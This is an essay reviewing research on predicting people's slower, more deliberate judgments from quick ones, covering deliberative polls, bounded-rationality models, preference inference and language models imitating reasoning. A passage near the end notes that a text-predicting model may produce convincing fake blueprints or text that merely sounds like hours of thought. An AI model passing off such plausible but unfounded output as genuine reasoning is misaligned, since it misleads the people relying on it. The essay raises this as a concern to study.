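Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler showed in 1991 that giving reasons can change what people like. They had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked from best to worst. Before rating the jams, some students listed their reasons for liking or disliking each one, while the others listed reasons for an unrelated decision. The students' ratings correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.11 on average for those who had analysed the jams, compared with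 0.55 for those who had not.

In a second experiment, students read about psychology courses they could take the following year. Those who analysed their reactions to the information agreed less with people who knew the courses, and tended to be less likely to sign up for courses that earlier students had rated highly.

Expert ratings may be a poor standard for which jam a student should enjoy, so in 1993 Wilson and colleagues used people's own later satisfaction instead. They let 43 students choose a poster to take home, either a reproduction of an Impressionist-style painting or a humorous picture. In the control group, 5% chose a humorous poster, compared with 36% of the students who had first written down why they liked or disliked each poster. Three weeks later, the students who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their choice than the control group.

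Wilson and colleagues' proposed explanation is that people give too much weight to the reasons that are easiest to put into words. It is easy to say that a jam is lumpy or a poster is funny, but hard to say what is good about a taste or a painting. People then adopt a preference that fits the reasons they came up with. Over the following weeks, their original feeling tends to return, and they regret the choice.

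Some invented numbers show how this could reverse a preference. Suppose a student would give one jam 8 out of 10 for taste and 3 for texture, and another 6 for taste and 7 for texture. If taste makes up 80% of the student's overall impression, the first jam wins by 7.0 to 6.2. If the student has to give reasons and finds texture easier to describe, taste might count for only 40%. The second jam would then win by 6.6 to 5.0, although the student's opinion of each jam's taste and texture has not changed.

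These experiments were small. The difference in poster choices among 43 students comes down to about one person in the control group and eight in the other. Later research suggests that the harm depends on the task. In 2000, John McMackin and Paul Slovic found that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like advertisements, but better at estimating uncertain quantities. The bolder claim that people make better complex choices after a distraction than after conscious thought has not held up well. In 2015, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues found no such advantage in a replication with 399 people.

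So it is safer to conclude that listing reasons can change a preference than that it usually makes the preference worse. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports an effect on judgments about moral dilemmas as well. Extra time alone makes little difference to these judgments on average, so what people do with the time may matter more than how much of it they have.

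A team collecting slow judgments about matters of taste should therefore not assume that people will make the same choice after an hour of writing out reasons as after an hour of looking at the poster.

### Time, information and company together

A deliberative poll gives people balanced background material, small-group discussions and a chance to question experts, as well as time to think. Organisers survey a sample of the public before and after this process. James Fishkin, the Stanford political scientist who developed the method, told Votebeat (2025) that the aim is to "get a better assessment of the will of the people".

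In June 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the organisation Helena held a poll of this kind with nearly 200 Pennsylvania voters. A control group answered the surveys without attending the event. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the share of participants dissatisfied with American democracy fell from 75% to 54%, and the share who said they respected opposing political views rose from 72% to 91%.

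Participants also changed their views on policy, though not all in one political direction. They became more supportive of ensuring that everyone who wants to vote can, of stricter voter identification, and of more visas for low-skilled workers. They became less supportive of rent control, free college tuition, and green cards for all noncitizens who graduate from American colleges.

A fall of 21 points among 200 people is too large to be sampling error. But the event changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether the voters were responding to the information, the experts, each other or the chance to think. Some may also have enjoyed the event and answered more warmly afterwards. One participant, a 62-year-old Democrat, told the Inquirer she doubted that minds had meaningfully changed.

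Larger polls show why a control group matters. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) studied two online deliberative polls run with Meta in 2022 and 2023, with 7,871 participants and 7,195 controls. It measured how much people's ranking on each question, from most opposed to most in favour, stayed the same between the two surveys. Its figures imply that, for two randomly chosen participants in 2022, the one more in favour before deliberation was still more in favour afterwards about 62% of the time on a typical question. Among the controls, who had no briefing or discussion, the figure was about 65%. In 2023, the figures were 66% for participants and 69% for controls.

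Deliberation reshuffled people's opinions a little on nearly every question. But most of that reshuffling also happened among the controls, who only took the survey twice. Goyal and colleagues treat the controls as people reconsidering their views on their own, though many controls may have answered inconsistently instead.

Discussion can also move people's opinions in different directions depending on who else is in their group. In a third poll, held at American colleges in 2021, Goyal and colleagues used a language model to rate each statement in the discussions as opposing a proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). In groups whose average rating was one point higher, opinion moved about 1.6 points further towards the proposal on a scale from 0 to 10. Among people who had said nothing about the proposal, it moved 1.2 points further. The briefing material could have influenced both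 what people said and what they later thought, so the link may not be entirely causal. But the organisers assigned people to groups at random, so if the discussion did influence them, the same person could have left with a different opinion had they been assigned to another group.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had people discuss 65 policy proposals with AI chatbots, for ten minutes on average, and compared the results with earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals. The average changes in opinion on each proposal were significantly correlated between the two, but the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed only in the polls. So a model that correctly predicted the general direction of opinion after a deliberative poll could still be wrong about whose opinions would change.

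### Reversals are the real test

If people seldom change their answers, their slow judgments are easy to predict accurately. On Bago and De Neys's problems, someone with no recording and no idea of how people think could be right 87% of the time for group sizes and 90% for syllogisms by always predicting that the final answer would match the first.

If 13 of 100 people would change their answer when given more time, a model that predicts no change for everyone gets 87 people right. A second model that correctly predicts 8 of the 13 changes, but wrongly predicts a change for 8 of the other 87 people, has the same accuracy. However, only the second model's predictions help identify who will change their answer. A study of extrapolation should therefore report how many reversals a model correctly predicted and how many it falsely predicted, as well as its overall accuracy.

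People sometimes change their answers for reasons unrelated to further thought, and those changes shouldn't count for or against a model's predictions. In a 2026 paper covered by PPC Land, Libby Jenke and Gary King found, across 59 surveys, that about 23% of people gave a different answer when they saw the same question twice in one survey. That is more than the share who changed their answers on Bago and De Neys's problems, though participants in that research saw each problem again immediately and could easily remember their first answer. For opinions, a team would need to ask a control group the same question twice without giving them more time to think. If 20% of the controls switch and 25% of the people who had an extra hour switch, most of the switching in the second group is probably not due to the hour.

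### A later answer may not be a better one

Even if we could perfectly predict someone's slow judgment, we would still need to decide whether anyone should act on it. With the jobs claim, the person who found the official figure has a good reason to trust their later answer, because they learned something relevant. The person who thought alone became more certain of a wrong answer without learning anything new.

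Many judgments can't be checked against an official figure. Legal scholars disagree about how much weight a rule's text should have against its purpose, so it isn't clear whether the people who waited 15 seconds judged better than those who answered in four. Someone who prefers the slower answers needs to argue for following the text, and can't do so just by pointing out that those answers came later.

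A fair procedure can be another reason to trust a later judgment. Hewitt and colleagues defend deliberative polls on the grounds that participants hear balanced information and opposing views, and mostly change their minds for reasons they recognise as their own. This defence is reasonable, but it depends on how the event was run rather than how long it took. Three hours of discussion among people who already agree would not deserve the same trust.

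For personal choices, we can ask people later whether they are happy with what they chose. The poster experiment shows why this is useful. A system that perfectly predicted which poster each student would choose after listing their reasons, and ordered it for them, would have given about a third of them a humorous one. By Wilson's account, many of those students would have been happier with the painting.

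## Can longer deliberation be inferred from shorter records?

Learning how fast judgments turn into slow ones requires both kinds from the same people on the same questions. Evans and colleagues collected about 25,000 judgments for this purpose from more than 800 people, and tested how well several algorithms could predict the slow ones. Ought hoped the work would help with distillation, which means training a fast AI system to predict human judgments. Under its plan, people would then use such systems to make better judgments, which later systems would learn to predict.

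### Four minutes on a blue whale

Some of the questions were Fermi questions, which call for a rough estimate from general knowledge. Two examples are whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg and whether the drive from London to Amsterdam is shorter than 371 miles. The others were statements by American politicians and journalists that professional fact-checkers had already rated, such as Rob Portman's claim that Ohio had lost over 100,000 more jobs since the stimulus package passed.

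For a Fermi question, volunteers had 15 seconds to give a probability that the statement was true, then 60 more seconds to change their answer, and then another 180. For political statements, the limits were 30, 90 and 360 seconds, and people could use a search engine. A slow judgment therefore came after at most about four minutes of thought on a Fermi question, or eight minutes of thought and research on a political statement. People could finish early, so some "slow" judgments took less than 30 seconds.

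The volunteers came through social media and wanted to get better at judging probabilities. Evans and colleagues had tried paying online workers in a pilot study, but could not find a payment scheme that discouraged both answering 50% to everything and looking up the Fermi answers.

In the team's notation, h(q, u, t) is the probability that person u gives for question q at time t, where t is 0 for the fast judgment, 1 for the medium one and 2 for the slow one. An algorithm's prediction is ĥ(q, u, t). The aim was to minimise the mean squared error over T, a set of person and question pairs whose slow judgments the team had held back:

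```
(1 / |T|) × Σ [ h(q, u, 2) − ĥ(q, u, 2) ]²
```

If an algorithm predicts 0.7 and the person says 0.9, that pair contributes a squared error of 0.04. The algorithm is trying to predict what the person will say, whether or not it is true.

To simulate a project that can collect few slow judgments, the team also withheld most of them from the algorithms during training. In the most extreme version, only 3% of the training pairs kept their slow judgment. The table shows the errors for that version and for the version that kept all the slow judgments in the training data.

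| Prediction | Fermi, all slow judgments | Fermi, 3% | Politics, all slow judgments | Politics, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on everyone's answers to the question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| SVD, a method used to recommend films | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Average answer, given whether the statement is true | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
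| The truth, with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |

The square roots of the scores give a typical error on Fermi questions of about 31 percentage points for the best method and about 37 for always answering 50%. The improvement was much smaller on political statements. The methods in the last two rows use the true answer, so they can't be fairly compared with the others, but they show how much predicting a person differs from predicting the truth. Always giving the true answer with certainty did worse than always answering 50%, because people are often unsure or wrong.

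The best method pooled everyone's answers to a question and fitted a straight line through them over time, without using the question's wording or the person's identity. Its success therefore came from different people tending to give similar answers to the same question, and is little evidence that one person's slow judgment can be worked out from their fast one.

This evidence is weaker still because the algorithms usually had no other judgment from the same person on the same question. For every slow judgment in the test set, the team removed that person's medium judgment on the question from the training data, and removed the fast one 80% of the time. This kept the training and test data well apart, but it makes the errors a poor measure of how well the algorithms can extrapolate from a person's own early thinking. The comparison also lacks the simplest such forecast, which is to repeat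 the fast judgment wherever it is available.

### Why the data disappointed

Evans and colleagues judged the dataset unsuitable for three main reasons. First, the slow judgments were more accurate than the fast ones, but by less than the team had hoped, which left little change to predict. Second, the team could not separate differences between people from noise. Half of the volunteers answered five questions or fewer of a given type, and when the team ranked people by accuracy on half of their answers and checked the ranking against the other half, it could not rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally good. Third, there were fewer than 2,500 questions of each type, too few for the algorithms to learn which ones people would find hard, and the language models of the time overfitted when the team tried them.

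A single probability also contains very little information. Fast answers were often 50% and then moved towards 0 or 100% as people thought. Confident fast answers were less likely to change. A fast answer of 50% therefore suggests that the person's view may move, but not in which direction.

A few spoken words could show which way someone's answer would move with more time. Suppose two people both say 50% to the question about the whale. One mutters that a loaded lorry weighs about 40 tonnes and a blue whale must be much bigger than that. The other says they have no idea. The first person is reasoning towards rejecting the figure of 50,000 kg, while the second could settle on any answer.

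Evans and colleagues similarly suggested that future work record the individual steps people take, either by requiring them to make their reasoning explicit or by logging their web searches. Logging seems safer, since requiring people to set out their reasoning is likely to change it. The team also recommended tasks that require participants to do more research and in which each extra bit of work slightly improves the answer, since people won't put in the time if they expect it to make no difference.

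### What extrapolation from speech requires

There are two ways to infer a later judgment from a short record. One is to collect many short records, each paired with a slow judgment, and learn which early remarks tend to go with which conclusions. This doesn't require a theory of thinking, but it takes many slow judgments and may fail on people or questions unlike those in the collection. The other is to model how a particular person thinks and simulate how their reasoning would continue. This could work with far fewer slow judgments, but it relies on four conditions, each of which can fail.

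The first assumption is that speaking did not change the person's thinking. In Russo's experiment, thinking aloud may have led students to calculate the value of gambles by multiplying, when they would have estimated it in silence. A model built from their speech would keep multiplying however long it ran.

The record must also contain whatever the later steps depend on. The people who wrote down their rules while learning a category knew things they didn't write down. A model built from such notes would start without that knowledge, and the longer it ran, the further its conclusions could move from those the learner would have reached.

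The inference also requires specifying the conditions under which people would spend the extra time. Evans and colleagues let people search the web for political statements but not for Fermi questions, because looking up the answer would have made the task trivial. Suppose a volunteer spends 15 seconds guessing the population of Moscow. Four more minutes without a search engine will improve the guess slightly, but a search engine will give them the answer within seconds, and almost nothing they said in the first 15 seconds will help predict it.

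Finally, the person must still use the procedures in the record when given more time. People who had 15 seconds to choose among gambles often used a different strategy from people with no time limit, so a model of the first group's strategy would predict the wrong choices for the second group, however long it ran. This condition is the hardest to check from a short record because a new procedure may leave no trace until the person starts using it.

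### The solver who never divides

In the Game of 24, many people who failed a problem that needed division had never tried dividing. An invented example shows how much a researcher could learn from short records about whether such a person would have solved the problem with more time.

Suppose one player has a 2% chance of trying division at each step, where a step is one operation in the search graph, and another player never divides. The chance that the first player goes 10 steps without dividing is 0.98^10, or about 82%. Over 100 steps, it falls to about 13%. So the two players will usually look the same in a ten-step record, even though the first would probably try division within 100 steps.

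A single division shows that the records came from the first player, since the second never divides. A ten-step record without division slightly favours the second player, who always produces such records, while the first produces them 82% of the time. Each one therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the second player by 1/0.82, or about 1.22. If both players start out equally likely, it takes about 15 independent records of this kind to reach odds of 20 to 1.

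The number of records needed depends on the starting odds and on how complete the speech is. If only one person in ten never divides, the same 15 records bring the odds that a player never divides to just over 2 to 1. If the first player says only half of their divisions aloud, the researcher needs about 30 records instead of 15. Wurgaft and colleagues gave each person only ten problems.

Even so, the only problem so far is too little data. As long as the probability stays at 0.02, fifteen records of 10 steps are as informative as one record of 150 steps, because every step is the same kind of trial. A team could easily collect short records and pool them.

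But people get frustrated and may change their approach. Suppose a third player never divides during the first 20 steps and then, if still stuck, has a 0.05 probability of trying division at each step. Over 100 steps, this player has a 98% chance of trying it. Yet their ten-step records have exactly the same probabilities as those of the player who never divides, so even a million such records would not change the odds between the two players.

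Seeing some division early on doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose three players each have a 0.02 probability of dividing at each of the first 10 steps. After that, the first player's probability stays the same, the second's rises to 0.05 as frustration grows, and the third stops dividing. Their chances of reaching step 100 without having divided are 13%, less than 1% and 82%, but we can't distinguish them from ten-step records, however many we collect.

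A researcher needs some long records to find out which pattern is common, but these can come from other people. If most people become more willing to try division after a long failure, a researcher can reasonably expect the same of someone whose record stops at step 10, though the prediction could be wrong for anyone unusual. Wurgaft's data could provide a first test. People tried more operations, including more divisions, on the problems they failed, but this would happen whether the rate of trying division was constant or rising. The search graphs also keep the order of the operations, so a researcher could look at the people who reached the tenth, twentieth and thirtieth steps without trying division, and count how often they first tried it at each of those steps.

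### Putting the limits into the model

Another approach is to include the limits on a person's thinking in the model from the start. A researcher could then estimate those limits from brief deliberation and relax them to predict the result of longer deliberation.

The usual model of imperfect choice treats mistakes as random. A person picks an action a with probability proportional to e^(α × EU(a)), where EU(a) is the action's expected utility, a measure of how good its results are for that person. If α is zero, they choose at random, and the larger α is, the more reliably they take the best action. But people often make the same mistake repeatedly. If someone smokes every day while wishing they could stop, a researcher who uses this model to infer their preferences will conclude that they like smoking.

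*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) added two systematic sources of error, false beliefs and temptation. It modelled temptation by dividing the utility of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k is how strongly the person favours what is close. If k is 1, a meal at a vegetarian cafe might be worth 10 and a doughnut 6. From home, the doughnut shop is 3 steps away and the cafe 5, so the doughnut counts for 6/4 = 1.5 and the cafe for 10/6, or about 1.7, and the person sets off for the cafe. If the route passes the doughnut shop, at its door the doughnut counts for the full 6 and the cafe, 2 steps further on, for 10/3, or about 3.3, so the person goes in and buys the doughnut.

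In the paper, Alice does just this because she fails to foresee her own change of mind. Beth has similar preferences but foresees it, and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The algorithm works backwards from the route to the person. It considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, foresight, k and α, which the paper calls θ, and weighs each by how well it explains the actions:

```
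P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)
```

In one example, a person chose doughnuts on two occasions out of three. A model without temptation implied that they preferred doughnuts. The new model favored the cafe, but only slightly, with a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred it. The researchers also showed 120 people earlier trips that suggested a liking for the cafe, then asked them to explain walks like Alice's and Beth's. Participants gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

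One could set k to zero in such a model to predict what Alice would choose if closeness had no pull on her. Using this to forecast what she would choose after thinking for longer assumes that more thinking weakens the pull. It might, but it might not if Alice spent the extra hour thinking about doughnuts. The experiments did not test this, because they did not give anyone more time.

### A budget for thinking

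In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) modelled the amount of thinking directly. They objected that in random-mistake models, the chance of a bad action depends only on how much worse it is, not on how hard the good one is to find. If the best exits of two mazes are equally valuable and equally far away, but the route is much harder to work out in one maze, a random-mistake model predicts the same choices in both. But a person who can look only a few moves ahead may settle for a worse exit in the harder maze.

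Like the 2018 project, their model treats human thought as an anytime algorithm, which can stop and give an answer at any step. The number of steps, β, is the person's inference budget, and nobody observes it. The probability that person i takes action a in situation s is therefore an average over possible budgets:

```
P(a | s) = Σ over β of  p(β | η_i) × π(a | s; R, f_β)
```

Here R is the person's goal, f_β is the state of the calculation after β steps, and π gives the chance of each action if the person stops there. The term η_i describes which step budgets person i tends to use. A researcher estimates R and η_i together from the person's actions. Trying every budget up to 20 steps takes no more work than trying 20 alone, because a 20-step calculation passes through all the shorter ones.

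In a first test, Jacob and colleagues created artificial maze-walkers with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. The model recovered these budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of moves, compared with 20% for a model with random mistakes. This was an easy test of whether the model could recover budgets, because the walkers chose their moves by the same procedure the model assumes.

In the harder case of chess, the researchers represented a player's thinking as a standard computer search that examines β positions before moving, and fitted this budget, β, to about 75,000 moves from human games. The estimated budgets were larger for stronger players, for players facing stronger opponents, and in games with longer time limits. When the researchers grouped games by time limit, the model predicted 44.15% of moves. A model that adjusted how the search explores, rather than how long it runs,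 predicted 43.61%, and one that imitated human moves without any search predicted 42.06%.

So the budget behaves as an amount of thinking should, but including it improves predictions only slightly. Jacob and colleagues also haven't tested extrapolation, because they estimated a separate set of budgets for each time limit, using moves made under that limit. A better test of extrapolation would be to fit the model to someone's fast games, raise the budget β by an amount chosen in advance, and predict the same person's moves in slow games. If the larger budget predicted those moves better than the original one did, that would be good evidence that we can infer how a person would think with more time from how they think with less, at least in chess.

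### Deeper search and no better play

A study of a simpler game gives a reason to expect trouble. van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, had people play a version of noughts and crosses on a board of 4 by 9 squares, where the aim is to get four in a row. Their model gives each position a quick score by counting features, such as three pieces in a line with a gap:

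```
score = Σ (weight of feature × number of times it appears) + noise
```

The model then looks ahead from the most promising moves, drops the poor ones and scores the resulting positions. At each move it also overlooks some features at random, as a distracted player might. Planning depth is the length of the best line of play the search has found when it stops. When fitted to each of 40 players, the model predicted 41% of the moves not used in the fitting. The squares its search visited also tended to be the ones people looked at.

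The researchers then gave 30 people a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, chosen at random for each game. Estimated planning depth rose with the limit, by roughly 0.6 of a move between 5 and 20 seconds, but the players did not win more. A possible explanation from the fitted model is that people also overlooked features more often with more time, by about four percentage points, which cancelled the benefit of looking further ahead.

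Fitting the model to the five-second games and then deepening only the search would have wrongly predicted stronger play at 20 seconds. The search changed as expected, but the prediction would have assumed that attention stayed the same, when in fact players had more lapses. With 30 players, the study could have missed a small improvement in strength. The reason for the extra lapses is unclear, though people may concentrate less when they have 20 seconds.

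Real chess gives a more encouraging result. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, picked two positions that had each come up more than 12,000 times in online games. They used a chess program to calculate how much a player stood to gain by thinking. If U is the chance of winning as judged by a deep search, the value of computation is:

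```
ΔU = U(best move after a deep search) − U(best move after a shallow search)
```

In one position both searches picked the same move, so the value of searching deeper was zero. In the other, the deep search found a move that raised the chance of winning by about 0.15. Players in slower games thought longer in both positions, but the increase was much larger in the second. Their moves improved only in the second position, where weaker players gained the most and the improvement levelled off after the fastest time limits.

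An analyst could have predicted this pattern without any record of the players' thoughts, by asking whether longer thinking could reveal anything new in the position. The evidence covers only two positions, and players choose their own time limits, so those in slow games may differ from those in fast ones. Still, the approach might work for some other questions. For the politician's jobs figure, an analyst could check whether the official table contains information that a first impression would miss. If it does, people with time to look it up will probably shift their views towards it, whatever they said in their first three minutes.

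### When stopping leaves no trace

In the board game, speech could also provide information that moves can't about when players stop searching. Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated planning depths mostly between 4 and 6 moves, more than players informally reported. They think part of the gap arises because their main model stops searching at random, so it often continues after its decision is settled. When they added a rule for stopping once further search was unlikely to change the decision, the estimated depths fell. But they couldn't determine from people's moves how strict that rule should be, because a player who stops early makes the same move as one who keeps searching without changing their mind.

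The stopping rule matters a great deal for extrapolation. Someone who stopped because they were sure will probably give the same answer after another hour, while someone who ran out of time may not. Remarks like "That wins, I'm done" and "I'll have to go with this" are easy to make, and would help distinguish the two even when their moves are identical. The researchers did not record speech, which could have helped determine this part of the model where choices alone don't settle it.

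### Goals and errors look alike

All these models assume something about how people turn goals into actions, such as that they carry out a search of a certain length or favour whatever is close. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that without such an assumption, nothing about people's goals can be inferred from their behaviour.

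They describe a person by two things. One is a reward function R, which gives a value to each action in each situation. The other is a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π, meaning a complete list of what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's skill, laziness and bias. An observer who knows the whole policy is looking for a pair that fits it:

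```
p(R) = π
```

For any policy π and reward function R, some planner p maps R to π, because p could ignore its input and always output π. A person's behaviour is therefore compatible with every possible goal, if we allow that they may be arbitrarily bad at pursuing it.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that favoring simpler explanations makes the problem worse. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward function. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy. The pair with the planner that ignores its input seems contrived, but it contains almost nothing else, so it is among the simplest. A pair in which the person's only goal is to do exactly what they do, which makes them perfectly rational, is also among the simplest. A realistic account has to include much more, such as why an irrelevant number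 seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes realistic accounts longer, though they don't prove it.

They do prove that an account and its exact opposite are about equally simple. Any reasonable pair of planner and reward function has an opposite, in which the reward function is reversed and the planner reverses its input before planning. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same. For example, the account that a chess player wants to win and plays well is hardly any simpler, on this measure, than the account that the same player wants to lose and is very bad at losing.

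The proof doesn't rule out predicting behaviour, because it gives the observer the complete policy. If that policy includes what the person concludes after three hours, there is nothing left to predict. The problem arises when an observer has seen only short thinking and tries to extrapolate by keeping the goal fixed and improving the planning. Alice, for example, ended up with a doughnut. If she prefers the cafe and gave in to temptation, better planning would take her to the cafe. If she prefers doughnuts and set off towards the cafe by mistake, better planning would take her straight to the doughnut shop. Both explanations fit the walk she took, but they lead to different predictions about what she would do with better planning.

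Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions about what people want and what counts as reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set would be enough.

Assuming that people make only certain kinds of error can help a lot. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) is about how people trade one kind of mistake against another when they make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts. Suppose a doctor treats patients whenever the chance of disease is above 10%. If the doctor is weighing the two possible mistakes correctly, they regard leaving a sick patient untreated as nine times as bad as treating a healthy one. An observer could not learn this from patients who were obviously sick or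 obviously well, because almost any doctor would treat the first group and send the second home. The paper proves that these preferences are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain, and that an observer can sometimes identify them exactly even if the person decides imperfectly. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the result relies on assumptions about the form the imperfection takes.

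### What speech can add

Strictly, the theorem also applies to speech, because speech is behaviour and a policy can include everything a person says. A planner that ignores its input would output Alice's words along with her steps. If she says "cafe today, definitely", an observer still has to assume that her words are related to her plans.

But this assumption is much easier to defend than one about what Alice ultimately wants, because researchers can test it. They can give people a goal, record them as they pursue it, and check whether the goal turns up in what they say. On simple tasks, what people report usually matches what they are doing.

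With that assumption, speech can distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. In one version of Beth's walk, a noodle shop near her route is closed, and she may not know it. She could be taking the long way round to avoid the doughnuts, or she could be heading for noodles. The algorithm of Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman does not rule out either explanation, because her steps fit both. If Beth says "I hope they've still got the ramen" as she turns the corner, it becomes far more likely that she is heading for noodles. We would then expect her to change her plans when she learns that the shop is closed, whereas someone avoiding doughnuts would carry on.

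Speech therefore helps most with the parts of the planner that a person attends to, such as what they believe, which options they have considered, what they are trying to do next and why they stopped. It helps less with influences they don't notice, like the smell from the doughnut shop, which Alice might never mention.

Thinking aloud helps least with deciding which parts of Alice's thinking were mistakes. She could report every thought accurately and still leave open whether the doughnut was a lapse or a sensible change of mind. Asking for her own verdict may not settle the question, because such verdicts are unstable, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out. They cite an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people judged what it would be rational to do in a puzzle about gambles. People gave different answers, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for a particular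 answer. The order of the questions can also change how people describe their values.

A team that wants to extrapolate by correcting people's mistakes could at least measure this instability. It could ask the same person which of their earlier steps they now regard as errors, and repeat this on several days with the questions in a different order and arguments from different sides. If Alice calls the doughnut a lapse every time, the team has a good case for removing it from the forecast. If her answer depends on who spoke to her last, the team should make two forecasts, one for each answer, and state the assumption each one needs.

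## Can language models continue human reasoning as the person would?

A researcher predicting what Alice would do with more time had to decide in advance which parts of her thinking to model, such as her foresight and how strongly a nearby doughnut tempted her. Developers could instead train a language model on many recordings of people reasoning, without listing what to model. They could then give it someone's first three minutes of thought about the politician's jobs figure and let it keep writing for the equivalent of three hours. If it wrote what the person would have thought, its conclusion would predict their slow judgment.

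### Simulated deliberation

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, worked out a version of this idea for groups in *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023). Chatbots constantly face questions of value, such as what to tell someone who asks about abortion, and technology companies mostly settle these questions by themselves. Some countries put hard policy questions to a mini-public, a small random sample of citizens who study an issue, discuss it and reach a decision. Leike proposed training a model to imitate such discussions, in four steps:

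1. Collect value questions, starting with ones that chatbots already need answers to.
2. Hire people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on them, with AI assistants to look up facts, and record what they say and decide. Each person also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions behind their views.
3. Train a language model to imitate each person's part in the discussion, given what they wrote about themselves.
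4. For a new question, run several copies of the model with different backgrounds, let them deliberate, and combine their conclusions, for example by a vote.

The main argument for the proposal is cost. A reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks or months, so nobody could hold one for each of millions of questions. Leike calculated that a 2023 chat model produced text about 200 times more cheaply than the fastest typist on the American minimum wage, so a dollar would buy tens of hours of simulated discussion. A user who objected to a chatbot's answer could start a simulated mini-public on it by pressing a button. Anyone could read the discussion, check whether it included their view, or add a participant with their own background. Leike wanted people to keep making the important decisions and saw the simulation as a cheap approximation for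 the rest.

Leike presented this as a step towards coherent extrapolated volition, which the LessWrong page *coherent extrapolated volition* describes as the idea that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Leike had the more modest aim of representing the values people have now. If those values changed, developers would record new discussions and retrain the model.

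The proposal still relies on extrapolation, because the model has to predict how people who discussed one question would discuss another. Leike also suggested giving the model extra computation and asking it to act as a smarter and more thoughtful person, which would go beyond anything the participants did. He acknowledged that education and practice in critical thinking tend to change people's values, so it is unclear how to make simulated people better at deliberating without changing what they care about.

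### Objections to the proposal

Leike listed several drawbacks. Nobody is accountable for a bad decision, because no person made it. The method of combining votes can determine the result. Models pick up stereotypes from their training text, and they will probably do worst on rare views and unfamiliar questions. Leike also thought that the models of the time could not faithfully simulate how people change their minds during a hard discussion. This last drawback is the most serious for anyone trying to predict slow judgments, because they most need to predict changes of mind.

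*The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* argues that many people who want AI to make democracy more deliberative would prefer a democracy without politics. That criticism matters less for a complaint about a chatbot's answer than for a decision about taxes, where people may accept losing partly because they had a chance to campaign and vote.

A comment in *Alignment: "Do what I would have wanted you to do"*, a discussion of a related idea, gives the example of blueprints for a working fusion power plant. Nobody knows how to build one, so any blueprints on the internet today must be fictional or wrong, and a model that predicts text well will produce a convincing fake. Similarly, a model that has learned only from short recordings may write something that sounds like three hours of thought without reaching the conclusions the person would have reached in that time. Long recordings would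 help, but only for reasoning up to roughly the length of the longest ones.

### How to tell whether an imitation is good

Leike considered three measures. Developers could check how well the model predicts people's exact words, but this mostly rewards getting the phrasing right. They could ask participants how well the model represents them, though some people may prefer a flattering version of themselves. Or they could compare the decisions of simulated and real mini-publics, which Leike considered closest to what matters, and also the most expensive. The comparison would also require measuring how often two real mini-publics agree on the same question. If they agree 80% of the time, nobody should expect a simulation to match either one much more often than that.

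Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained language models to stand in for individual members of a group (*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, 2025). Their data came from groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom who were looking for common ground on political questions. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers concluded that training a model to write one person's part is feasible.

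They also argued that a good stand-in leads the group to an equally good outcome for its members. Requiring the same words is too strict, because many differences in wording don't affect the result. But checking each reply separately is too lenient, because small differences can grow over several exchanges. However, each person in these discussions wrote only twice, so the study tests whether a model can replace someone for a short exchange, not whether it can carry on after the person has stopped.

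### What a student says next

*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) tested continuations only one utterance long. The study used recordings of ten university students thinking aloud while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. The recordings contained 630 utterances, each followed by a step that the software marked right or wrong. The researchers told GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to act as a novice student and produce the next utterance. In one condition, the model saw only what the student had just said. In the other, it also saw the problem, the student's earlier entries and the software's feedback.

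The researchers compared utterances using a standard measure of similarity in meaning, on which identical texts score 1. The model's continuations scored 0.16 on average against what the students said next, and 0.19 with the extra context. These scores are low, but it is hard to tell how low without knowing how closely two students' remarks would match at the same point.

The results on coherence are easier to interpret because they compare the model directly with the students. The model's continuations were closer in meaning to what came before than the students' were, by 0.22 with the short context and 0.44 with the long one. They were also much longer. After one student said only "Two atoms", the model began "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step" and then worked through the whole problem.

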